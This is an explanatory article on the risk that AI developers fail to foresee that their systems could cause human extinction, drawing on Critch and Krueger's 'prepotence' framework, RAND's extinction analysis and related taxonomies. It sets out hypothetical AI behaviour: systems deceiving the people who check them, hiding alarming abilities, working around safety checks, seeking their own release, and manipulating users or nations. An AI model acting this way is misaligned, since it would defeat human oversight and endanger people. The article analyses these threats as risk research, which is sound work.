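# The danger of AI developers who do not foresee that their systems could cause human extinction

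## The claim and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies and research groups that design and train AI systems and decide when to release them. One worry is that a developer might build a system powerful enough to cause human extinction without knowing it has that power. The developer would then take fewer precautions than it otherwise would, making extinction more likely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls this "unrecognized prepotence". It defines prepotent AI as AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humans could not stop.

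The claim raises three questions. Do developers fail to foresee the danger? Does that failure make extinction more likely, or would the same system have done the same damage if better-informed developers had built it? Do developers who know of the danger act in a way that lowers it? Even if the answer to the first question is yes, the other two remain open, because another safeguard can contain a danger the developer missed, and a developer who knows of the danger can still press on because a rival would build the system anyway.

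### How developers make an AI system

An ordinary computer program follows instructions that programmers wrote line by line, and people can read them to learn what it can do. Most of today's leading AI systems are instead neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. At first the output is nonsense. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network can do the task even though nobody wrote instructions for it.

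*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) explains that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn to predict the next word in a sequence. Earlier language models mostly served a single purpose, such as translation, and did badly at anything else. Larger networks with a newer design turned out to be "surprisingly general" and could handle a wide range of tasks. Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly.

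Developers learn what a model can do largely by trying it out. They can't tell whether it can find security holes or plan an experiment by reading the network itself, so they give it tasks and look at the results, which the industry calls capability evaluation. If nobody thinks to test for an ability, it may go unnoticed until a user comes across it.

Deployment means putting a system to use where it can affect the world. A company deploys a model when it releases it to the public, but also when it lets the model write code or run experiments inside the company. If a system already in use becomes prepotent, Critch and Krueger treat that moment as the deployment of prepotent AI, because humans lose control from then on much as they would have if the system had been prepotent from the start.

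Alignment is how well what a system does matches what the people it should serve want. In Burden and colleagues' definition, those people may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A misaligned system need not be hostile or broken. Burden and colleagues retell the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system far cleverer than any human that is told to make as many paperclips as it can. It does what its makers asked by converting the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it has reason to prevent interference, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Critch and Krueger use a blunter test for prepotent systems, counting such a system as misaligned if its deployment would leave the human species unable to survive. A developer can therefore be wrong about how powerful a system is, about what it will do with that power, or both.

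### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe is a broader term, and much writing about AI conflates the two. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the broader term to include a world without humans, a world where civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and a world where civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in some terrible form. With AI, the third category includes futures in which people survive but machines decide everything that matters.

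Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk* is wider in another way, because it covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. On a literal reading, human extinction would not meet the first condition if intelligent machines survived, and would count as an existential catastrophe only if it met the second. The philosopher Hilary Greaves adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that some extinctions are not existential catastrophes. Humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, and extinction that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. This exception does not apply to AI in the coming decades, because any extinction it caused would be early.

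Critch and Krueger mean only human extinction. They chose this narrower notion because survival is a fairly concrete outcome and nearly everyone agrees that it matters, whereas people could argue endlessly about which futures count as ruined if humanity survives. They still leave open whether humanity would be extinct if digital copies of human minds kept running after the last biological human died. They also mostly set aside cases in which people could have prevented their own extinction at every step but never did.

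The surveys use looser wording. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expects everyone to live on under the rule of machines could truthfully give a high answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reuses that wording with language models as the respondents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that another question, about the long-run effects of AI, offered the category "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", where extinction is only an example.

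Individuals differ in the same way. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given odds that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", an outcome some people might survive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the same company, has spoken of extinction, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, yet it lists Amodei's figure alongside those of ten other people. Anyone comparing these figures first has to check what each person was estimating.

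### The worry from 1951 to 2023

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a radio talk for a BBC discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) considered what would follow if thinking machines were possible. The machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and would soon outstrip human powers. In the passage that Critch and Krueger quote, Turing concluded that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". His worry there was about the machines' power, and it did not depend on whether their builders foresaw the outcome.

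Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), introduced the question of foresight. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was modest. Programs that learned to play checkers had become markedly better than the people who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play, and their tactics could be quite unforeseen. Wiener thought people could in principle understand such machines, but might work out what a machine was doing only long after it had finished.

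Wiener compared the maker of a fast learning machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles are sound but the patient falls because they cannot sense their body's position. The maker may be able to stop the machine but lack the information to act, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener therefore advised being quite sure, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is the one people really desire.

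In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", an idea people still argue about. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans in all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Burden and colleagues quote his claim that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to Gizmodo, Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. But a developer who starts this process may understand the first machine and none of the later ones, which would make the outcome hard to foresee.

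For decades, the idea that AI could wipe out humanity was speculation. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that runaway machine intelligence could cause human extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees later placed Vinge and the more optimistic futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues think Rees's scepticism was reasonable at the time, because nobody had yet produced a formal framework or observations to support such large claims.

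Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded a small institute for safe advanced AI in 2000, shifted attention from the machines to the people building them. In a draft of *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it" (Yudkowsky, 2006). Hardly anyone would press a button knowing that it would cause a worldwide disaster, but people might well press one that they were sure did something else. Yudkowsky wrote that this could happen if researchers pile up working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system, and expect it to be friendly anyway. In his account, not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, so long as the builders know that they don't know. A companion chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment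 of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), makes the related point that even reckless people need a world in which to pursue their ends, and would probably be "quite taken aback" to find that they had destroyed it.

That sketch concerns a mistake about the system's aims, but Yudkowsky also described a mistake about its power. People who hear the word "intelligence" tend to picture a gifted professor, which makes it sound sensible to say that intelligence is no match for a gun. Human intelligence produced guns, so an estimate of what a more intelligent system could do has to allow for inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

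Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the arguments of this period and brought them to a far larger audience. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that systems with very different goals would tend to converge on some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and preventing interference. Humans are made of usable atoms and depend on many local resources, so Bostrom concluded that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct", a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes.

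Critch and Krueger did not start from superintelligence, because they thought a system could be unstoppable without excelling at everything. They also classified the possible catastrophes by what the developers knew and intended. A team may fail to recognise a system's power, or recognise its power but not its misalignment. It may lose control of a system it knew was dangerous, or release one on purpose. Sometimes no single team is responsible. They did not set out to show that extinction was likely, and they judged the AI of 2020 too limited to pose that threat.

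By 2023 the heads of several AI companies shared this worry. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", together with dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement gives no probability or date and mentions no particular system. A signature is good evidence that the signer had considered the possibility of extinction, but much weaker evidence that they would recognise the danger in a system their own company was about to release.

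### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Writing in November, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) says in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the leading models can program, do mathematics and research, use software tools, and work coherently over extended periods. Conitzer reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say will stay out of reach for long. The models write research papers from scratch, though often in poor prose, and a number of hacking events have made the danger they pose to computer security undeniable. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked one model, in a single prompt, to train as large a language model as it could. It did so without further help and then, when asked, began improving the result, which remained small and weak for lack of computing power. Inside the companies, AI already does part of the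 work of making the next model, and people do the rest. There is less direct evidence on whether AI could do all of it, which would start Good's chain of self-designing machines, but the major AI companies and several startups are now pursuing that goal. The number of developers has also grown. The 2026 survey of language models, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put its question to 241 models from 33 developers, all through one commercial service.

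## What an AI system would need to be able to end humanity

A system can be very good at programming or research without having the power to end humanity. Critch and Krueger call a system prepotent if it meets two conditions, great impact and unstoppability. They measure impact against everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A change is unstoppable if the people alive at the time could not halt or reverse it, even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

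This definition does not depend on how the system works. The system need not be conscious or malicious, or even a single program. Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, including units built by rival companies. The second condition also depends on people as much as on the machine. If a war wrecked humanity's ability to respond, a system already in use could become unstoppable without any change to its code.

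Prepotent AI falls between a broader category and a narrower one, and each category contains the next.

| Category | What its deployment does | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Possibly stop or reverse the change |
| Prepotent AI | Changes the world at least that much, and unstoppably | Possibly channel the change, but not end it |
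| Unsurvivable AI | Creates conditions in which the human species cannot survive | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch gave an example of AI that is only transformative. A robot sells solar panels door to door so cheaply that the world stops needing fossil fuels, which upends relations between states. People could still stop the robot if everybody agreed not to answer the door. Critch thought people could probably give up electricity too if they all decided to, but only with great difficulty, because society is so entangled with it. An AI technology could become unstoppable through this kind of entanglement, without fighting anyone.

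Critch could also imagine a prepotent system that builds health and education services around the world and looks after everyone permanently. People could not stop such a system, but they would survive it. Critch still advised against trying to build one, because a developer who tried and failed would not get a second attempt.

If system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth uninhabitable, Critch and Krueger's definitions leave open whether A brought that about. This gap matters for developers whose models help to build other models.

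### Why the definition does not mention superintelligence

Critch and Krueger accept that superintelligence, as Bostrom describes it, would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival, but they don't accept that a system would have to excel at everything to do so. They also note that Bostrom assumes something close to a rational agent, which chooses its actions to serve its goals, when he argues that a superintelligence would be unstoppable. They wanted a concept that would still apply to systems that don't work like that. Critch also wanted a new concept because people who wait for superintelligence may put off dealing with a threat that arrives earlier.

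A system could be superintelligent without being prepotent, because intelligence alone does not give it power over the world. The blogger jbkjr asks in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* whether such a system is a meaningful idea. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list autonomy, access and persistence as conditions separate from capability. A brilliant system on an isolated computer would lack access unless it could persuade someone to provide it. Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat their conditions as a universal checklist, since people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy.

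### Three routes to prepotence

Critch and Krueger describe three abilities, any one of which might be enough. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. A system with this ability could build a prepotent successor, or become prepotent itself by expanding its activities until people could no more contend with them than other animals can contend with human industry.

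In science and engineering, this requirement is higher than Bostrom's standard for superintelligence, which compares a system with the best individual brains. It is lower only in that the system could be poor at everything else. In 2020 Critch thought that self-sustaining manufacturing was very far away conceptually, but that it might not be very long before people could build robots that make more robots. The research half of the requirement looks closer now that, according to Conitzer, the leading models can program, write papers and train other models. The physical half depends on machinery, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, has warned policymakers that a single software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

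Fast replication takes far less intelligence. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system and copy itself faster than the body can respond. A machine that copied itself and consumed the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene would be prepotent for the same reason. Critch found this less plausible than runaway manufacturing and did not know how hard such a machine would be to build.

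Finally, a system skilled at influencing people could lead nations to hand over control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, attributing it in large part to one person's words at a time of political unrest. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined a system that wins public office, brokers deals between countries and uses threats and offers to break up every attempt to organise against it. This example does not fit neatly with the definition of prepotence, which depends on what people could do if they all agreed. If the system's only strength were keeping people divided, a united humanity could switch it off. It would become prepotent once it had used its influence to gain something that people could not take back simply by agreeing to, such as control of weapons or food production.

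### The human fragility argument

Since a prepotent system need not kill anyone, Critch and Krueger need a further argument to get from unstoppable change to extinction. They call it the human fragility argument:

1. Most possible future states of the Earth would be unsurvivable for humans.
2. A prepotent system changes the Earth on a global scale, and people cannot stop or reverse the change.
3. So if nobody makes any effort to render the system safe, it will probably bring about a state that humans cannot survive.

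They add that more and better-coordinated effort would lower the risk. But without a rigorous theory of human safety, it is hard to tell how dangerous a particular system is or how much of the danger further effort would remove.

The first premise depends on humans having specific physical needs. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars. Critch compares possible Earths to planets, most of which would kill a human visitor. It is hard to dispute that most physically possible Earths would kill humans, but the comparison is less informative about moderate changes to today's Earth, to which people have shown they can adapt.

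The second premise is true by definition, but the definition measures change against what humanity has already done, and eight billion people are still alive after that. A change of the same size, even an unstoppable one, might level off before it affected the air or the water enough to threaten human survival. The argument therefore works only if the change keeps growing. Critch and Krueger recognise this when they write that many kinds of change would breach some condition for human life "if compounded over time".

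They also grant that any particular path to an uninhabitable Earth is unlikely, but argue that human life depends on many conditions and that breaching any one of them is enough. If, purely for illustration, there were 100 such conditions and a system had an independent 1% chance of breaching each, the probability of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, the chances would probably not be independent. A system that protected the oxygen supply because people need it would presumably protect the water too, and a system indifferent to people might protect neither. Most of the risk therefore depends on whether the system's behaviour takes account of human survival at all.

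The step from "most possible states" to "probably" is the weakest in the argument. If U is the set of unsurvivable states, the risk is the sum of p(s) over every state s in U, where p(s) is the probability that the system brings about s. The first premise establishes that U is large, but it gives no values for p(s). The share of possible states that are in U would equal the risk only if the system picked a future at random. Critch and Krueger recognize this problem and describe the danger as a question about the distribution from which the system comes, which they say depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety.

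Developers train AI systems on human writing, reward behaviour that people find useful, and would lose their customers if humanity died out. Their systems should therefore be more likely than randomly chosen ones to lead to futures that resemble those people describe and want. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists a similar objection to a related argument, namely that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have goals that are bad for humans.

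Training on human writing may not make a system safe, because that writing records what people do as well as what they want. Critch and Krueger think human-driven change already has the potential to destroy the species as a side effect. A system that pursued ordinary economic aims on a far larger scale, with nobody able to stop it, could do the same. Developers also can't collect training examples in advance from the world that the system would create. Critch suspects that people who expect a prepotent system to be easy to align have lost track of how complex society is, but he admits that "maybe I'm the confused one".

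So the argument cannot be used to estimate a probability for any system that a company might build, because every company makes some effort to get the behaviour it wants. It shows that nothing in physics would protect people from an unstoppable system, and that their survival would depend on whether the company's effort had been good enough. Critch and Krueger do not say how much effort would be enough. They cite both the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems should be expected to fail catastrophically and research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident.

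### How hard it would be to kill everyone

The fragility argument treats human deaths as a by-product of change. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper, examines deliberate killing instead. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

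Researchers examined three threats commonly regarded as existential. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be cataclysmic, but it would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Some people would survive and might rebuild.

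Engineered pandemics worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could neither determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

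The third threat was global heating. Ordinary climate change, even if it sped up, would not cause extinction, since people could move to the poles. Deliberate mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could, in principle, leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found AI's role in it unclear. They also noted that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a much smaller population might not survive the next natural disaster.

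Across all three cases, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- extinction as its objective;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection;
- a way to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died.

An AI that lacked any of these four capabilities would fail to end humanity. Vermeer's article in Scientific American states that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. It also states that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". These statements are compatible because people could unintentionally build an AI that then kills deliberately.

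The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that a system far cleverer than RAND's researchers would have no reason to keep to the three methods they examined. It also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any period.

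The Dutch example shows that taking control is much easier than extermination, and the scattered survivors in RAND's analysis would be a smaller obstacle to a system with centuries to find them. But the example does not show that a system in control would want them dead. A commenter on the post also fairly objected that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, so RAND's critics ought to name a method that RAND missed.

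RAND's later work is less reassuring about whether people could stop such a system. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three last-resort responses to an AI that had spread around the world. *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) reports that none of them was reliable.

### Whether extinction needs an intention

RAND's claim that extinction must be somebody's objective conflicts with *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which includes cases where nobody intended the killing. The paper defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, a slightly looser standard than RAND's. It sorts every possible case into five categories by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, some individuals or an AI. Each scenario goes in the first category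 that fits it, so the categories don't overlap.

In the story for the first category, nobody sets out to wipe out humanity. Robots take over nearly all work and gain legal rights, and humans become a small minority of consumers and voters. It becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than to grow food. Pollution that harms only people goes unchecked. People protest but have little economic or political power left. Machines kill those who turn to violence, and most of the people who remain starve or die of other side effects. In RAND's terms, the machines control the physical systems and can run without human maintainers, but they do not have extinction as an objective and do not need to hide anything.

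Some of Critch and Tsimerman's categories involve an intention to kill but still do not meet RAND's first requirement, because nobody in them wants humanity to die out. The categories borrow a rule from homicide law under which a person who means to kill one victim, and kills many others in the process, has murdered them all. In the story about states, automated border defences escalate into a world war. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, planning to bargain with its private vaccine.

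Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories only as possibilities. The stories are weakest in explaining how the last survivors would die, which is where RAND's analysis is strongest. The starvation story accounts for the deaths of "most remaining humans" but not for those of a few thousand people fishing or farming somewhere remote. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an account of extinction has to show why intervention, adaptation and survival all fail, and that evidence for one step does not support the others. But RAND's finding about intention comes from three scenarios in which an attacker must overcome people's efforts to stay alive. It does not cover the situation the fragility argument describes, in which an economy keeps expanding until no habitable place remains.

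### A narrow system that meets the definition

Imagine a machine that only turns raw material into copies of itself. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program, and it would score close to zero on any test of general ability. Suppose it spreads over land and sea faster than people can clear it away. It is then prepotent, because it changes the Earth more than farming did and people could not stop it even if they all agreed to. If its spread ruins the air or the soil, it is also unsurvivable, even though it has no objective to cause extinction and deceives nobody.

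Nobody has built such a machine, and its narrowness is a reason to doubt that anyone could. To thrive in every environment and outlast every countermeasure, it might need to adapt in ways that such a simple device could not.

A narrow system can also get its power from whatever people connect it to. Even a Noema essay that calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely points out that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* ran on a very simple program, which set off bombs under defined circumstances. The machine was dangerous because of the bombs, though a real one connected to today's arsenals would leave survivors, according to RAND.

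An AI system might also become unstoppable in a more ordinary way, because people depend on it. Suppose a program that only manages crops and food deliveries worked so well that every older way of feeding billions of people disappeared. People could still switch it off, but many would then starve, so it is debatable whether the program would count as unstoppable. Critch would probably lean towards yes, since he told the Future of Life Institute that dependence is "a major mechanism" by which a technology can become prepotent.

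### What a developer would have to notice

A high score on general ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for prepotence, so a developer who watched only for that could miss it. The developer would have to look at the particular system and its surroundings and find out:

- whether the system, together with all its copies and anything it goes on to build, could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did;
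- whether it is strong enough in research and engineering, replication or persuasion to escape human control, however weak it is elsewhere;
- which weapons, factories, robots or essential services it can reach, directly or by persuading people;
- whether it could keep running without human help;
- whether people could still shut it down, given how widely it has spread and how much they rely on it.

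Whether a system has what it would need to end humanity can change after release, even if the developer does not modify it. Another group might publish an algorithm that gives the system an ability it lacked, or users might gradually become unable to do without the system.

The developer needs to foresee only that nobody could stop the change once it began, not how people would die, because after that point nobody could correct a mistake about the system's behaviour. Critch and Krueger think that recognising this reliably requires a rigorous scientific theory of prepotence that works even for systems whose behaviour obscures what they can do.

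## The different ways a developer can fail to foresee the danger

Suppose a company is about to release a system that could in fact end humanity. The people who decide on the release could be in any of four states of mind:

- Unawareness: they have never considered that the system could cause extinction.
- Dismissal: they have considered it and given it a negligible probability.
- Misjudgement: they accept that AI could cause extinction, but wrongly think that this system lacks the power to do so or is aligned.
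- Disregard: they believe the risk is substantial and go ahead anyway.

People who disregard the risk have foreseen it and made a bad choice anyway. People who are unaware of the risk, dismiss it or misjudge it have a wrong or incomplete understanding of the system, and the right information might stop them.

The information a developer needs depends on why they fail to foresee the danger. An unaware developer may need only a colleague who raises the possibility. A dismissive developer has already heard it and needs evidence strong enough to raise a very low estimate of the risk. A developer who misjudges a particular system already accepts that AI in general could cause extinction, so they need facts about that system, from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, rather than more general arguments. Developers who disregard the risk already know about it, so to change what they do,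 someone would have to alter their incentives or have the authority to stop the release.

Dismissing the danger can be hard to distinguish from disregarding it. A developer who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 might call that negligible. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected eight million deaths, which many people would call substantial. Two observers could therefore agree about what the developer believed and still disagree about whether the developer dismissed the danger or disregarded it.

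### Critch and Krueger's decision tree

Critch and Krueger suppose that an unsurvivable AI system has come into use, then ask yes-or-no questions about its developers in a fixed order. They classify the case by the first question answered "yes".

Critch and Krueger first consider whether a single team was mainly responsible for the system. If none was, the event is type 1a, uncoordinated development. In their example, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for machine-learning developers and is one key ability short of being prepotent. Group B then releases an open-source algorithm, and Group A's system finds it and uses it to gain that ability. Some people in each group may see the danger and carry on because their own incentives favor it, much as countries keep emitting carbon. Critch and Krueger also suggest this type for developers too poorly coordinated to see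 clearly what they are building. They warn that published algorithms and hardware could accumulate as a kind of "AI pollution" until some combination of them proves fatal.

If one team was responsible and failed to recognise that the system was, or would become, prepotent, the event is type 1b, unrecognized prepotence. This type has two sub-cases.

In one sub-case, the system becomes prepotent after release. The developers may lack information about how the system now interacts with the world, have the information but not pay attention to it, or study it closely and still fail to predict the outcome. For example, if billions of people came to depend on a food-delivery program, its developers might never learn that the older ways of feeding them had disappeared, might not read a report about it, or might read the report and see only a successful product.

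In the other sub-case, the system is already prepotent on the day of release. The developers either did not assess its power or assessed it wrongly. The system's behaviour may mislead them. If developers keep discarding systems that display alarming abilities, they may be left with systems whose alarming abilities don't show. A system that can plan and reason about people might also learn to work around the checks that block its objective.

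A perfect test at release would detect power that the system already has, but it might miss power that the system later gains from new customers. Critch and Krueger also argue that developers who fail to foresee a system's power are more likely to have missed its misalignment, because they planned their safety work for a weaker system.

Type 1c, unrecognized misalignment, covers a team that knew or suspected its system was prepotent but failed to see that it was misaligned. Such a team might intend the system to improve the world permanently and overestimate how well it will do so. Here too, the system may deceive the people checking it.

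Critch and Krueger classify an event as Type 1d, involuntary deployment, if the team recognised that its system was both powerful and misaligned, but the system was deployed without the team's permission. In some cases, the team keeps a dangerous system in a laboratory to study it and then loses it. Someone may release it by accident, much as an operator's mistake can cause a nuclear meltdown. Hackers or soldiers may seize it, perhaps without knowing what they have. The system may also acquire its own release as a goal and find a way to achieve it. In other cases, a system already in use becomes unsurvivable against its developers' wishes, because of interactions they failed to control or because a war or similar shock has weakened humanity's ability to cope.

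The remaining type, 1e, is voluntary deployment. The developers may not care whether humanity survives. They may be a military or terrorist group that hopes to threaten its enemies with the system. Or they may be ordinarily decent people persuaded by a morally confusing argument, possibly one that an AI system produced.

### How the tree maps onto the states of mind

| Type of event | Likely state of mind of the developer |
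|---|---|
| 1a, uncoordinated development | Any of the four, and possibly a different one in each group |
| 1b, unrecognized prepotence | Unawareness, dismissal, or misjudgement of the system's power |
| 1c, unrecognized misalignment | Usually misjudgement of the system's alignment |
| 1d, involuntary deployment | None fits well, since the developer knows the danger and tries to contain it |
| 1e, voluntary deployment | Usually disregard |

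Type 1b includes developers who need different kinds of help. The theory of prepotence that Critch and Krueger call for would help a team that had tried to measure its system's power and got it wrong, but a team that had never thought about extinction would have no reason to consult it.

The order of the questions also means that the classification omits some mistakes. A team that was wrong about both power and alignment goes under 1b, which does not record its mistake about alignment.

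The tree's yes-or-no form creates a more serious mismatch. A team might see a 10% chance that its system is prepotent and misaligned, and release it anyway. If recognising prepotence means thinking it more likely than not, the event is type 1b and looks like a failure of foresight. But the team believed the risk was substantial and went ahead, which is disregard. Someone using the tree to work out why a disaster happened could therefore recommend better tests to people who already understood the odds.

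The terrorist group under 1e raises the opposite problem. If it thought it could call the system off, it had not recognised that the system was unstoppable, so it arguably belongs under 1b despite its malice.

The tree also includes only disasters. It leaves out a developer who gave no thought to extinction but released a harmless chatbot, so nobody could use it to estimate how often developers fail to think about the danger.

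### Whether the harm was deliberate

Three years later, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted a wider range of harms, from mass unemployment to extinction, by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. When no unified group was accountable, they called it "diffusion of responsibility". Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. No company had planned it, and people could reverse the damage.

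Harm is "bigger than expected" when a unified group was responsible for the system and expected it to have no major impact on society. In one of the paper's stories, a company tests an advice chatbot for six months and finds that users almost never regret using it. It then releases a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often tells people to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. This is harmless during the test, which does not include whole groups of friends. After the release, friends who have all received the same advice encourage each other to leave their jobs and colleges together. The story resembles Critch and Krueger's case of a system that gains its power after release, though on a far smaller scale.

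A harm is "worse than expected" if the creators wanted a large impact and wrongly thought it would be good. Critch and Russell imagine an email assistant that learns to make its users anxious, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. This category corresponds to unrecognized misalignment in the earlier tree.

Critch and Russell then ask whether the creators expected a substantial risk to society. If the creators expected one but did not intend harm, the category is "willful indifference". This question fits disregard better than Critch and Krueger's question about recognition, because a person can expect a risk without being sure of the outcome. The last two categories are deliberate harm by criminals and by states.

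Indifference can also keep a developer from seeing the danger. Critch and Russell point out that every unintended harm becomes more likely when creators don't care about the consequences. A company that doesn't care has little reason to find out what its system can do, so it may be sincerely mistaken about a danger it would have ignored anyway.

The later taxonomy by Critch and Tsimerman is less useful for studying foresight because it sorts catastrophes by who intended to kill. If nobody intended to, all four states of mind fall into the same category, unintentional omnicide.

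### Why unawareness is not a probability of zero

Economists and logicians who study unawareness usually distinguish between being unaware of an outcome, such as a developer's system causing human extinction, and giving it a probability of zero. In *Unawareness*, the economist Schipper (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception and ordinary uncertainty as a lack of information. A gambler at a roulette table knows all the possible results and their odds. An investor in a new industry may know the possible results but be unable to put odds on them. An unaware person has not conceived of all the possible results.

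A developer who is certain that humanity will survive a product launch may make different choices from one who has never considered the question. Suppose a contract pays $100 if humanity survives the launch. The certain developer would value the contract at $100 and would care if someone halved the payment, but would not care about any payment promised in the event of extinction. The unaware developer's choices would not respond to either payment. Both payments would have to be in small print that the unaware developer does not read, since reading it would end the unawareness. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2013) identifies unawareness by this pattern, in which neither an event nor its opposite affects a person's choices.

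A well-known theorem concerns how hard it is to describe mathematically someone who fails to foresee a possibility. The usual model starts with a set of all the ways the world might be. At each of them, a person considers some subset possible, and knows a fact if it holds throughout that subset. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone who plans a house and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway. This person does not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say that they know they don't know.

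Dekel and colleagues propose three requirements for unawareness:

1. If you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
2. You can never know that you are unaware of some specific thing.
3. If you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

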